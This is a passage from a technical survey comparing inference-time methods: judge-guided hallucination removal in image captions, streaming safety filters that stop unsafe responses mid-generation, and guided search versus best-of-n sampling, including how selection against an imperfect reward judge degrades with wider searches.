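Models that describe images often mention things that aren't there, such as a fork beside a plate. *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checks each object as soon as the generator has written its name. If the judge flags the object, the program deletes the name, blocks that word and its synonyms, and lets the generator continue. The program allows at most 40 corrections per description.

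The judge is a simple formula applied to the generator's internal state, mainly its attention, the weights that determine how strongly the generator uses each part of its input. LLaVA-1.5-7B, the main generator tested, has 1,024 attention heads, each of which computes its own weights. For every head, the judge takes the attention on the image and the attention on the first token of the input, where attention tends to go when it isn't needed elsewhere. Together with three measures of the generator's confidence, this makes 2,051 numbers, which the judge combines into one risk score.

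The judge has to weight each attention head separately because the heads react in opposite ways. When the generator invents an object, attention to the first token rises in 455 heads and falls in 569. A plain average across heads does no better than chance, ranking an invented object as riskier than a real one 50% of the time. The weighted combination does so 93.5% of the time, compared with about 70% for the confidence measures alone, since models often invent objects with great confidence.

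Yang and colleagues set the threshold so that about 90% of real objects would pass, and also tried a stricter one that would pass about 70%. The table shows results on AMBER, a set of images with known contents. Coverage is the share of an image's objects that the description mentions.

| Generator and setting | Mentioned objects that are absent | Coverage | Descriptions with any invention |
|---|---|---|---|
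| LLaVA-1.5-7B, no judge | 7.8% | 51.0% | 36.4% |
| 90% of real objects pass | 4.4% | 50.8% | 19.1% |
| 70% of real objects pass | 2.8% | 38.2% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, no judge | 7.4% | 68.4% | 44.3% |
| 90% of real objects pass | 1.9% | 55.6% | 10.2% |

For LLaVA, the milder setting removed almost half of the inventions with almost no loss of coverage, presumably because the rewritten text often mentioned another real object. For Qwen2-VL, it removed more inventions but lost 13 points of coverage. A false alarm here makes the program delete something true.

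The judge also worked on a different set of 4,500 images without retraining, though the benefit was smaller. The share of captions that mentioned an object known to be absent fell from 8.9% to 7.9%. These captions were only about 12 words long, and the program intervened in 15% of them. Writing a caption took 2.7 seconds instead of 1.7. The method checks only the names of objects, so it would miss a wrong colour or count.

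### Stopping a response as it streams

Chatbots usually display a response while the model is still writing it, so a safety classifier that runs on the finished response can flag harmful text only after the user has read it. A streaming filter judges the text as it arrives. *FreoStream* (2026) defines it as a model that labels each new token safe or unsafe, given the request and the response so far, and blocks generation at the first unsafe label. Because the filter has no access to the rest of the response, it may block a harmless answer on a sensitive subject, such as a history of chemical weapons.

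The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a filter of this kind, with versions of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. To train it, the developers needed to know where in a response the harm begins, but their data only labelled whole responses. They found the point with two tests:

1. Several language models continue the response from a given token. The token passes this test if a classifier for complete responses objects to at least 85% of the results.
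2. A prompted model with 235 billion parameters reads the text up to that token, without guessing what follows, and must agree that it is already unsafe.

The first token that meets both conditions marks the start of the harm, and every later token gets the same label. The second condition is needed because a harmless opening sentence could meet the first if the models tend to continue it badly.

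A long response also gives the filter many chances to be wrong. As *NExT-Guard* (2026) explains, evaluators count a response as unsafe if the filter flags it at any point. If a filter wrongly flagged one safe token in 2,000, independently, it would stop about 8% of safe 160-token responses. Qwen3Guard therefore acts only when two tokens in a row look unsafe or controversial. On English responses, its streaming versions score about two to three points lower than the versions that read the complete response. For the largest model, the streaming version scores 81.1 and the other 83.9, on a scale that combines missed harm and false alarms.

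Other filters reuse the generator's internal state, which avoids running a large second model. *Kelp* (2025) does this with a small added module that tracks how risk develops over the response. It describes an earlier method, Streaming Content Monitor, that applies a linear classifier to the generator's last layer and depends on labels for individual tokens. Such filters need access to the generator's internal state, so a company that receives only text from another company's model can't use them.

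Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SentGuard* that single tokens carry too little meaning, so their filter checks whole sentences. They trained the 4-billion-parameter filter on 62,000 complete and partial conversations. The table shows average results over five test sets for this filter and three others. The two marked "complete" were designed to read finished responses.

| Filter | Unsafe responses flagged within two sentences | Average sentence of first flag | Safe responses wrongly flagged |
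|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard, 4 billion | 90.5% | 1.7 | 7.4% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8 billion | 69.6% | 4.6 | 9.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, 8 billion (complete) | 77.9% | 3.3 | 18.5% |
| Llama Guard 4, 12 billion (complete) | 58.1% | 6.1 | 11.5% |

One of the five sets comes from the same source as SentGuard's training data. Without that set, SentGuard's lead over Qwen3Guard-Stream narrows to 12.9 points (90.7% against 77.8%), and their false-alarm rates are almost equal, at 8.1% and 8.5%. The delays also run from the start of the response, not the first harmful sentence, so they aren't exact reaction times.

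A false-alarm rate of 7.4% would be a serious problem in ordinary use. If one response in a hundred were unsafe, then out of 10,000 responses the filter would catch at most 100 unsafe ones and wrongly stop about 730 safe ones. The false-alarm rate in ordinary use is probably lower, because the test sets contain many harmless questions that sound dangerous, but most of the responses the filter stops could still be safe.

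SentGuard holds back each sentence until the filter approves it, but this adds little delay because the generator is already writing the next one. Yu and colleagues estimated the delay for an average response of 160 tokens, split into 16 short pieces, with each check taking 36 milliseconds. Pausing the generator for every check would add 576 milliseconds. Running the checks in parallel adds 36 milliseconds if the generator writes no more than 160 tokens per second, and about 100 milliseconds at twice that speed. The filter has to run 16 times for such a response, but stopping unsafe responses early saves some computation. On the five test sets, SentGuard stopped them after 5 to 27% of their text on average.

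## Comparing guided generation with best-of-n at equal cost

Guided generation and best-of-n both tend to improve with more computation, so comparing them means little unless both use the same amount. Researchers measure computation in several ways, and which method performs better can depend on the measure they choose.

### Counting the cost

The simplest measure of compute is the number of tokens the generator writes, including those the program deletes. In a beam search, most of the tokens are deleted. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) reports a beam search in which the generator wrote more than 200 million tokens to produce answers totalling about 9 million.

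Tokens alone leave out the judge. A common estimate is that a model performs two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token it processes:

computation ≈ 2 × tokens × (generator's parameters + judge's parameters)

Fadeeva and colleagues apply this formula to a generator of 1.5 billion parameters. A plain majority vote over 25 answers takes 45 trillion operations per problem. Weighting the votes by the scores of a 7-billion-parameter judge takes 253 trillion, although the generator writes the same amount of text.

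The formula assumes that the judge stores its results for text it has already read. If it rereads the whole prefix at each step of a twelve-step solution, it processes 6.5 times as much text.

Methods that use the same amount of computation can differ in waiting time. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, distinguish total tokens, which measure computation, from sequential tokens, which the model has to write one after another. When a 120-billion-parameter model wrote eight answers per question, it produced 32,000 tokens in total but only 5,000 in sequence, because it can write the answers in parallel. A beam search also extends its prefixes in parallel, but it has to wait for the judge after every step, and a count of sequential tokens doesn't include those pauses.

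A fair test also gives both methods the same judge and a good rule for choosing the final answer. In Cinquin and colleagues' experiments, best-of-8 averaged 72.7% when the program ranked answers by the judge's score for the last step, but 67.6% when it added up the scores of all steps, a rule that favours long solutions. A guided method could easily beat the weaker version even if guidance didn't help.

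Finally, the comparison has to use the measure that fits the user's needs. Accuracy is the share of problems for which the program returns a right answer. Pass@n is the share for which at least one of n answers is right, whether or not the program picks it. Pass@n is the better measure when a program can check every answer, as with a formal proof, but someone who sees only one answer needs accuracy. Cinquin and colleagues' generator had a pass@8 of 79.8%, seven points above the accuracy of best-of-8. On 100 competition problems, Fadeeva and colleagues' method had a pass@n of 85% and an accuracy of 80%, compared with 80% and 78% for a weighted vote, so selecting a final answer cut its lead from five points to two.

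### Small budgets and hard questions

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, an influential early comparison, that the better method depends on the budget and the question. They tested PaLM 2-S*, a Google model of unpublished size, on 500 competition problems. They first tried a judge trained on the human labels from Lightman and colleagues, but even best-of-n could exploit its errors, probably because those labels were for GPT-4's solutions. They therefore trained a process reward model on rollouts from PaLM 2-S* itself.

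The comparison covered budgets of up to 256 answers. Both beam search and best-of-n ended with a vote weighted by the judge's scores, so the final selection favoured neither. Beam search was clearly more accurate with small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and with large budgets it often fell behind best-of-n.

Snell and colleagues then sorted the problems into five levels of difficulty, according to how often the generator solved each one in 2,048 attempts.

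| Difficulty | Result |
|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2 (easiest) | Beam search got worse as the budget grew, while best-of-n did not |
| Levels 3 and 4 | Beam search was consistently better |
| Level 5 (hardest) | Neither method made much progress |

In another method, the program looked ahead before scoring a step by letting the generator write up to three more steps, and then scored the result. This should give a better estimate of the step's value, but the extra text used up the budget, and the method generally did worse than the others with the same budget. Some searches produced solutions that ended in repetitive steps with little content, or that stopped after one or two steps, which suggests that the program was finding text the judge overrated.

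Picking the best search method for each difficulty level nearly matched best-of-64 with only 16 answers. That fourfold reduction leaves out the computation needed to measure difficulty. Snell and colleagues also tested a version that estimates difficulty from the judge's scores, without the known answers, but it still needed 2,048 samples per question. A practical system would need to estimate difficulty with much less computation. The comparison also counts only answers, so it doesn't measure waiting time.

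For the hardest questions, a larger generator may be a better use of computation than either method. Snell and colleagues compared their model with one about 14 times larger, and the larger model was the better use of computation on those questions.

### Tree search with an unreliable judge

Cinquin and colleagues tested a wider range of searches on 23 sets of mathematics problems. The generator and the process reward model each had 7 billion parameters. The method that used the most compute was Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly selects a promising prefix, adds a step, completes the answer, and uses the judge's score for that answer to update the average score of every prefix on the path.

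| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote over eight answers | 71.4% | 82 million |
| Best-of-8 | 72.7% | 82 million |
| Best of 6 next steps | 71.6% | 56 million |
| Best of 20 next steps | 71.2% | 187 million |
| Beam search keeping four prefixes | 71.9% | 210 million |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 million |

Neither beam search nor Monte Carlo tree search differed significantly from best-of-8 in accuracy, although both generated much more text. Beam search generated as much as best-of-20 would, and Monte Carlo tree search generated 11 times as much as best-of-8. These results don't prove that the methods are equally accurate.

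Monte Carlo tree search has a low average because of one problem set, MMLU-STEM (multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics), where it scored 31.7% compared with 74.0% for best-of-8. Without that set, the averages are 73.0% and 72.6%, so the search may be as accurate as best-of-8, though it uses far more compute. The paper's overall conclusion understates the value of the search that used the least compute, which chose the best of six next steps. It used about a third fewer tokens than best-of-8 and scored only 1.1 points lower.

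Cinquin and colleagues attribute this result to the judge. Near the end of a solution, its scores correlated at about 0.5 with whether the answer was right, but ten steps earlier the correlation was about 0.37. A search relies on those early scores, while best-of-n needs only the later ones.

Some of that decline would occur even with a perfect judge, because an early prefix leaves more of the outcome undecided. In the bakery problem, the generator has an 80% chance of success after a correct first line and a 5% chance after the wrong one. At that point, a judge whose scores equaled these probabilities would have a correlation of 0.76 with the final result. A perfect judge's correlation would rise to 1 once the answer was complete.

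The results for next steps are better evidence against the judge. Raising the number of candidates from six to twenty gave the judge more good steps to choose from but did not improve accuracy. The judge's scores were also more closely related to correctness on problems like those in its training data. Best-first search, which always extends the highest-scoring prefix anywhere in the tree, was an extreme case. It averaged 46.0% and reached a final answer only 53% of the time.

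### Answers per hour

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a different ranking in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*. With the same generation budget for each method on mathematics problems, Monte Carlo tree search was the most accurate, followed by beam search, best-of-n and majority vote. When they limited running time instead, best-of-n led at first, but Monte Carlo tree search overtook it with more time. Beam search needed longer to reach comparable accuracy.

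Search may have done better here than in Cinquin and colleagues' tests because the judges' training data included similar problems. The judges were trained on Math-Shepherd's labels and the human-labelled PRM800K collection, which also supplied some of the test problems. The change in ranking when the methods are compared by running time is easier to explain, since best-of-n can write all its answers at once and needs the judge only at the end.

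Chen and colleagues' search comparison covers only mathematics. For code, they used the judge to choose among finished programs. With eight programs per task from a 7-billion-parameter generator, a judge trained on mathematics raised accuracy on the HumanEval+ programming test from 81.1% to 86.0%, and one trained on code raised it to 84.2%. Both judges started from a 72-billion-parameter model. A judge trained on mathematics can therefore help choose among finished programs, but these results don't show whether it could guide the generator while it writes one.

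### Wider beams without a judge

Agarwal and colleagues' results look like strong evidence against guided generation. They tested eight open models, including several reasoning models, on AIME competition problems and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Widening the beam left accuracy unchanged or reduced it. For the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, accuracy fell sharply when the beam held more than two prefixes.

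But Agarwal and colleagues describe their beam as one of "high probability partial hypotheses" and mention no separate judge, so the program apparently kept the text to which the generator assigned the highest probability. The experiment therefore tests whether likely text is also correct, and does not show whether a good judge would help.

The main comparison was between beam search with a width of eight and a majority vote over eight answers. Across seven models and four problem sets, beam search was better in 2 of 28 cases, tied in 2 and worse in 24. The largest gap was on the 2024 AIME problems, where a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 33.3% with beam search and 83.3% with the vote. The two methods used similar numbers of tokens on that model.

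### Accepting or resampling each step

Fadeeva and colleagues' verifier-guided self-consistency (VGSC) provides a more direct test, because the same judge scores the steps in the guided method and the finished answers in the baseline. For each of its five solutions, it draws up to five candidates per step and accepts a candidate with probability

(correctness × future success)^α

where α is the guidance strength.

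Suppose a candidate scores 0.95 for correctness and 0.80 for future success. The program accepts it with probability 76% when α = 1, but only 6% when α = 10. If another candidate scores 0.95 and 0.60, the program accepts it with probability 57% when α = 1 and 0.4% when α = 10. Raising α makes the program much more selective, but the program then usually rejects even the better candidate.

After five rejections, the program uses a fallback rule to choose one of the rejected candidates. Low-scoring steps are overrepresented among them, because high-scoring steps are more likely to be accepted. To correct for this, the program gives each candidate the weight w / (1 − w), where w is its probability of acceptance. A candidate with w = 0.5 then has nine times the weight of one with w = 0.1, instead of the five times it would have if the weight were w.

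If the judge's scores are exact, a step that the program accepts before reaching the limit comes from the intended distribution, and only the fallback introduces bias. Fadeeva and colleagues proved that this bias shrinks quickly as the limit on candidates rises. With a limit of five, however, the program used the fallback at 46% of steps even with the weakest guidance, and at 67% with α = 10, the most accurate setting. The rate at α = 10 ranged from 20% on the MATH competition problems to 83% on commonsense questions, so outside competition mathematics VGSC mostly makes a weighted random choice among five candidates.

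The main test used the 1.5-billion-parameter generator and two 7-billion-parameter judges, one for correctness and one for future success. Accuracy is averaged over five sets of problems in mathematics, science, common sense and logic.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per problem | Trillion operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 47.9% | 587 | 2 |
| Majority vote, 25 answers | 56.2% | 14,778 | 45 |
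| Weighted vote, 5 answers | 54.5% | 2,964 | 52 |
| Weighted vote, 25 answers | 59.4% | 14,791 | 253 |
| Weighted vote, 25 distinct answers | 60.6% | 14,655 | 249 |
| Beam search on step correctness | 46.0% | 19,837 | 339 |
| Beam search on future success | 58.7% | 12,337 | 211 |
| Beam search on future success, then a vote | 60.7% | 12,639 | 217 |
| Particle filtering | 57.5% | 15,045 | 288 |
| VGSC, α = 1 | 59.5% | 10,138 | 195 |
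| VGSC, α = 5 | 61.9% | 13,839 | 265 |
| VGSC, α = 10 | 63.1% | 15,179 | 290 |

Beam search on step correctness used about 160 times as much computation as a single answer and was less accurate. In one problem about prime numbers, it used eleven steps to list the terms of a sequence. These steps were all true and scored 0.999 or higher, but they brought the solution no closer. Ranking by future success avoided much of this trouble. Voting among the completed prefixes raised the accuracy of the search on step correctness from 46.0% to 57.0% with almost no extra computation.

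The fairest comparison uses VGSC with α = 5, which took about 5% more computation than the weighted vote over 25 answers and was 2.5 points more accurate. With α = 1, VGSC matched the vote's accuracy using 23% less computation.

Better versions of the baseline reduce VGSC's lead. The row for distinct answers uses a method that repeatedly returns to the most probable unexplored branch and completes it with the most likely tokens, so that no two answers are the same. This method uses the judge only at the end, yet VGSC at α = 5 is only 1.3 points ahead. Weighting each of the 25 votes by the lowest step score in the answer, instead of the product of all its step scores, also helps. It raises the ordinary weighted vote to 61.1%, within one point of VGSC at α = 5 and within two points of VGSC at α = 10.

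The computation figures also favour VGSC. Its two judges differ only in their last four layers, so Fadeeva and colleagues count the 24 layers below them once, although their software ran two separate models. By the same formula, running two separate models would take about 470 trillion operations at α = 10, nearly twice as many as the weighted vote over 25 answers. They also describe the computation figures as averages per MATH problem, although the accuracy figures cover all five sets. VGSC may save less computation on the other sets, because it reaches its limit of five candidates much more often there.

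### Changing the generator or the judge

The same paper repeats the comparison with other models. α is fixed at 10 in the table, and the numbers in brackets are trillions of operations. The beam search ranks prefixes by future success and ends with a vote.

| Generator and judge | One answer | Weighted vote, 25 answers | Beam search | VGSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, 7B judge | 34.1% (5) | 55.3% (307) | 61.1% (307) | 62.5% (728) |
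| Qwen 1.5B, 7B judge | 47.9% (2) | 59.4% (253) | 60.7% (217) | 63.1% (290) |
| Gemma 4B, 7B judge | 58.8% (8) | 70.2% (477) | 66.8% (257) | 69.7% (476) |
| Qwen 1.5B, 19M judge | 42.1% (2) | 55.0% (49) | 52.3% (63) | 54.9% (35) |

The Llama row shows the clearest advantage for guidance at equal estimated computation, with beam search beating the weighted vote by 5.8 points. VGSC scored another 1.4 points higher but used 2.4 times as much computation. With Gemma, VGSC and the weighted vote scored nearly the same at equal computation. Among the three generators paired with the 7-billion-parameter judge, guidance helped most with the one whose single answers were least likely to be right.

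The small judge in the last row takes the generator's internal state as input, so it needs very little computation to run. With this judge, neither the weighted vote nor VGSC at α = 10 improved on a plain majority vote over 25 answers, which scored 55.5%. VGSC at α = 10 scored within a point of the majority vote with 28% less computation, and at α = 20 it scored slightly higher than the majority vote, at 56.2%.

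A judge that doesn't suit the task can also give a worse result than no judge. One question was whether "pink" would appear on a dictionary page with the guide words "parrot" and "property". It would, because it falls between them alphabetically. A plain vote gave the right answer, but the judge gave higher scores to solutions based on whether the words were related in meaning, so both the weighted vote and VGSC gave the wrong answer.

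### Why the results differ

A simplified calculation explains much of the disagreement. Suppose a solution has eight steps and is right only if every step is right. Best-of-5 writes 40 steps in the form of five whole solutions, then chooses one solution. A stepwise method also writes 40 steps, but it writes five versions of each step and keeps one before moving on.

We assume that the judge of finished answers picks a wrong answer 10% of the time when the candidates include both right and wrong ones. In the last two columns, the stepwise method's judge errs 10% or 20% of the time.

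| Chance that a step is right | One answer | Best-of-5 | Stepwise, 10% errors | Stepwise, 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 78% | 93% | 89% | 80% |
| 80% | 17% | 54% | 57% | 31% |
| 60% | 2% | 7% | 42% | 18% |
| 20% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 1% |

On easy problems, the generator usually writes a right solution within five attempts. The judge can then spoil the result with a wrong choice, and it chooses only once in best-of-5 but up to eight times in the stepwise method. On harder problems, five complete solutions rarely include a right one, so guidance is worth the added risk. When a step is right only 20% of the time, about a third of the steps have no correct version among five candidates, and neither method solves many problems. Snell and colleagues found a similar pattern across their five difficulty levels.

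The budget matters for the same reason. In the 80% row, raising the number of candidates from five to twenty takes best-of-n from 54% to 88%, because at least one solution is almost always right. The stepwise method with a 10% judge error rate falls from 57% to 43%, because the judge can only choose badly when a step has a wrong candidate. All five candidates for a step are right about a third of the time, but all twenty almost never are.

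The calculation understates how well guided methods perform, since real generators recover from some mistakes and a beam search can keep more than one prefix. VGSC also votes among five solutions, so a mistake in one of them need not make the final answer wrong. But the comparison between the last two columns is realistic in one respect, because judges are usually less accurate on unfinished text. Doubling the error rate turns a small lead over best-of-5 in the 80% row into a large deficit, which fits Cinquin and colleagues' results.

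Better judgement of unfinished work can reverse that outcome. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Keystone*, demonstrated this for image generators. By asking specific questions about blurry previews, such as whether they contained exactly four bananas, they beat best-of-8 with every other judge they tested, using less than half the generator's computation. (That figure excludes the cost of the judge.)

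Similarly, the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) recommends best-of-n for simple tasks with a large budget and beam search for hard questions with a small one. It reserves Monte Carlo tree search for complex problems and judges that are at least 90% accurate. The calculation suggests that no single accuracy threshold is enough, because the same error rate does more damage in a longer solution.

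### Reasoning models

On Fadeeva and colleagues' problems, the main generator took only three to eleven steps on average. Reasoning models write much longer drafts, in which they try several approaches and correct some of their own mistakes. *ThinkBooster* (2026), which introduces a software framework and a benchmark that reports accuracy and computation together, notes that it is hard for a program to find where each step ends in such drafts.

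*Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) avoids this difficulty by judging blocks of text, which doesn't require defining a step. Its 1.5-billion-parameter judge guided DeepSeek reasoning models of up to 14 billion parameters. The method reached higher accuracy than best-of-n or a majority vote could, and matched their accuracy with less computation. This is evidence that guidance can work on long reasoning, even with a small judge. But the judge was trained on drafts from a small reasoning model, and its developers expect to have to retrain it as newer generators produce different text.

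Stronger models could make either guided generation or best-of-n more favourable. They get more steps right, which favours best-of-n on any fixed set of problems, but people also give them harder problems. When a model can correct itself, an early mistake does less harm, so catching it immediately helps less. Guided generation is also harder to use with closed commercial services, which often don't let a program continue from a chosen prefix. For those services, *ThinkBooster* offers methods such as best-of-n and majority voting, which need only complete answers.

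## Errors that grow as the search gets wider

A wider search raises the chance that the generator writes a good step, but also that the judge overrates a bad one. The calculation with eight-step solutions held the judge's error rate fixed. In practice that rate can rise with the number of candidates, because the program always picks the candidate with the highest score, and a very high score is often partly due to the judge's error.

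### Why the highest score is usually too high

Suppose ten candidate steps are equally good, and the judge gives each one its true score plus a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. The highest of the ten scores will be about 1.5 points too high on average. With 100 candidates the excess is 2.5 points, and with 1,000 it is 3.2. The excess grows because a larger pool tends to contain more extreme errors, even though the judge is just as accurate. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the item's value.

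The highest-scoring candidate can still be a good choice even if its score is inflated. Suppose the candidates' true quality also varies, with the same standard deviation as the judge's errors, and both follow a normal distribution. On average, half of the top scorer's lead over a typical candidate then reflects higher quality. Its true quality is about 1.1 points above average in a group of ten candidates and about 1.8 points above average in a group of 100. Widening the search therefore improves the choice, but by less than it raises the winning score. A wider search can do harm when the judge's errors are larger for some kinds of text than for others, or when many similar candidates share the same error.

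### A limit on the number of candidates

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, derived a formula for the largest useful pool. They assume that exactly one of n candidates is correct and that the others are all equally bad. Δ is the gap in true quality between the correct candidate and the rest. The judge adds an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ to every score. The argument takes three steps:

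1. The correct candidate's error averages zero, so its score is on average Δ above the true quality of the wrong ones.
2. The highest score among the n − 1 wrong candidates is on average about σ · √(2 log(n − 1)) above their true quality.
3. The search should help as long as Δ is larger than this excess. Solving for n gives the limit:

largest useful pool = 1 + e^(Δ² / 2σ²)

| Δ/σ | Largest useful pool | Largest useful beam width |
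|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 91 | 9 |

The last column assumes that a beam of width k holds k prefixes and that each gets k continuations, for k² candidates in total. Because the ratio is squared inside an exponential, a modest improvement in the judge allows a much wider search. Beam-search results from Gan and colleagues are consistent with this: with a 1.7-billion-parameter generator and a 4-billion-parameter judge, the advantage of their training method was clearest when each prefix had many continuations.

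The limit is conservative. The formula counts a single higher score as a failure, but a beam search keeps k candidates, so it loses the correct one only if at least k wrong ones score higher. Real pools often contain several correct steps. The approximation in step 2 is also too high for small pools. With a ratio of 2, the average excess doesn't reach Δ until there are about 27 wrong candidates, while the formula allows only seven.

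The formula has a more basic problem as an explanation of why a search does worse than no search. If all the errors follow the same distribution, a higher score always makes a candidate more likely to be the correct one, so taking the top score can't be worse than picking at random. With a ratio of 2 and eight candidates, the judge picks the correct one 71% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random pick. With 91 candidates, far beyond the limit, the judge still picks it 33% of the time, compared with 1.1% at random. The success rate falls as the pool grows only because the formula keeps the number of correct candidates at one, while a real generator writes more correct steps as it writes more wrong ones.

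### The same search with two judges

Dalal and colleagues ran beam searches on MR-BEN, a set of 5,975 questions in ten subjects. One judge was the generator's own perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model, and lower perplexity counted as a higher score. The other was a 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels. The table gives accuracy for three generators of 7 or 8 billion parameters. At width 1, the generator writes a single answer with no selection.

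| Generator | Judge | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Perplexity | 71.3% | 71.1% | 71.2% | 71.4% |
| Llama | Perplexity | 59.7% | 58.4% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| Mistral | Perplexity | 42.4% | 42.0% | 41.0% | 38.5% |
| Qwen | PRM | 71.7% | 73.8% | 73.9% | 75.1% |
| Llama | PRM | 59.2% | 63.4% | 64.7% | 65.4% |
| Mistral | PRM | 42.3% | 50.8% | 47.9% | 51.2% |

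At width 4, guiding by perplexity did not improve Qwen's score and lowered the other two generators' scores by 4 to 5 points. Guiding with the PRM raised all three scores, by 3.4 to 8.9 points. The standard errors reach 3.7 points, but part of that comes from differences between subjects, which affect every width alike.

These results fit the formula but don't test it closely. Dalal and colleagues didn't measure Δ or σ. They inferred from the results that their ratio is low for perplexity and may be at least 2.33, the minimum the formula requires for width 4, for the PRM. They also didn't find a width at which the PRM began to do harm, because one run on one subject at width 4 took about a week on an A100 processor.

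A developer could see a warning in the perplexity scores without knowing the right answers. When Mistral answered high-school biology questions, the two highest scores were less than 0.1 apart in 44% of 2,770 selections. In one case the program chose a wrong path over a correct one by 0.009. Margins this small suggest that the choice is close to random, though they can also occur when the top two candidates are nearly identical. For a more direct check, Dalal and colleagues suggest comparing widths 1 and 2 on a small set of problems and widening further only if width 2 helps.

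### Falling behind repeated sampling

Yu, Li and Wang (2025) tested much wider searches in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*. Their beam search generated eight candidates for each prefix it kept. They compared its pass@n, which they call coverage, with that of independently sampling the same number of finished answers. They used two judges, one trained on the final results of complete answers and the other a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels.

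The table shows beam search's lead over repeated sampling, in percentage points, for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on MATH500. The last row comes from models trained without level 5 problems.

| Problems | Outcome-trained judge, 1 answer | Outcome-trained judge, 32 answers | PRM, 1 answer | PRM, 32 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
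| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Guided search led with one answer but fell behind with 32. The gap was larger on hard problems than on easy ones, and largest on unfamiliar ones, even though guidance is supposed to help most on hard problems.

Guided search and repeated sampling finished the same number of answers, but guided search generated about eight times as much text. Its lead with one answer may therefore come from the extra computation, and its deficit with 32 answers would be larger if both methods generated the same amount of text. However, pass@n favors repeated sampling, because 32 varied answers are likely to include a correct one and no judge has to find it.

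Yu, Li and Wang examined where searches that kept eight of 64 candidates at each step, guided by the outcome-trained judge, failed. They sampled 4 or 16 continuations of each candidate and counted it as viable if any continuation reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failures, the program had discarded every viable candidate at some step. In the rest, the generator had written no viable candidate at some step. Some incorrect candidates also pass the viability test, so some of the discarded candidates counted as viable were poor.

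Drawing the surviving candidates at random, with better odds for higher scores, kept a viable path more often than taking the top scores. With the most even odds tested, the share of selections that kept a viable path rose by 1.6 percentage points on grade-school problems and 11.2 points on unfamiliar level 5 problems. Those odds were almost equal. If scores run from 0 to 1, the highest-scoring candidate was at most 11% more likely to be drawn than the lowest-scoring one.

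Nearly random selection did better than selection by score, which couldn't happen if the judge's errors were independent and of equal size. A likely explanation is that the judge overrated whole groups of similar wrong paths, which then filled the beam together. The improvement applies to single selections, and Yu, Li and Wang did not report how many more problems a complete search would solve.

### Reward hacking in best-of-n

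Best-of-n takes the top score only once per question, but it isn't immune. With enough samples, the pool will include an answer that the judge badly overrates. Suppose 30% of a generator's answers are right, 69% are wrong in ordinary ways, and 1% are wrong in a way that gets the highest score of all. The judge ranks all the other answers correctly. Best-of-n then returns a right answer only if the pool contains at least one right answer and no overrated one, which has probability

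0.99^n − 0.69^n

| n | Chance of returning a right answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 4 | 73% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 64 | 53% |
| 256 | 8% |

The average score of the returned answer rises with every row of the table, but accuracy peaks at ten samples and then falls sharply. Researchers call this reward hacking, which happens when a system gets a high score without the quality the score is meant to measure, whether or not anyone intended it.

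Khalaf and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, average true quality changes direction at most once as the number of samples, n, grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call reward hacking inevitable, but their theorem also covers judges for which more samples always help. When quality rises and then falls, it has only one peak, so a developer can find the best n by checking a sample of answers against a more reliable standard.

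In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) found the same rise and fall with a 3-billion-parameter Llama generator. Accuracy on grade-school problems peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. On BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks, it peaked at 17.3% and fell to 1.7%.

### Hedging against the judge

One remedy is to rely less on the top score. Soft best-of-n draws one of the n answers at random, with probability proportional to e^(w · score), where w is the guidance strength. Suppose the overrated answers in the example above score 1.0, the right ones 0.8 and the ordinary wrong ones 0.2. With w = 7 and a very large pool, the program returns a right answer about 85% of the time. Ordinary best-of-n would almost never return a right answer from the same pool. Raising w to 20 lowers the rate to about 36%, because the program then picks the overrated answers more often.

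HedgeTune, Khalaf and colleagues' method for setting w, looks for the point at which more guidance stops helping. Raising w makes higher-scoring answers more likely, which improves quality only while score and true quality still rise together among the answers the program is likely to return. HedgeTune therefore finds the w at which their covariance is zero. It needs true scores for a sample of answers, which might come from people or from a judge that is too expensive for everyday use.

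In a simulation with a 1.4-billion-parameter generator, the judge made errors only on the top 5% of answers. Even so, tuning w raised average true quality by about 10% over ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50.

Softer selection may help less when a system has several goals. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested softer selection on robot control, with 75 candidates at a time. The benefit was modest, and no single guidance strength was best for both safety and task completion under every type of judge error.

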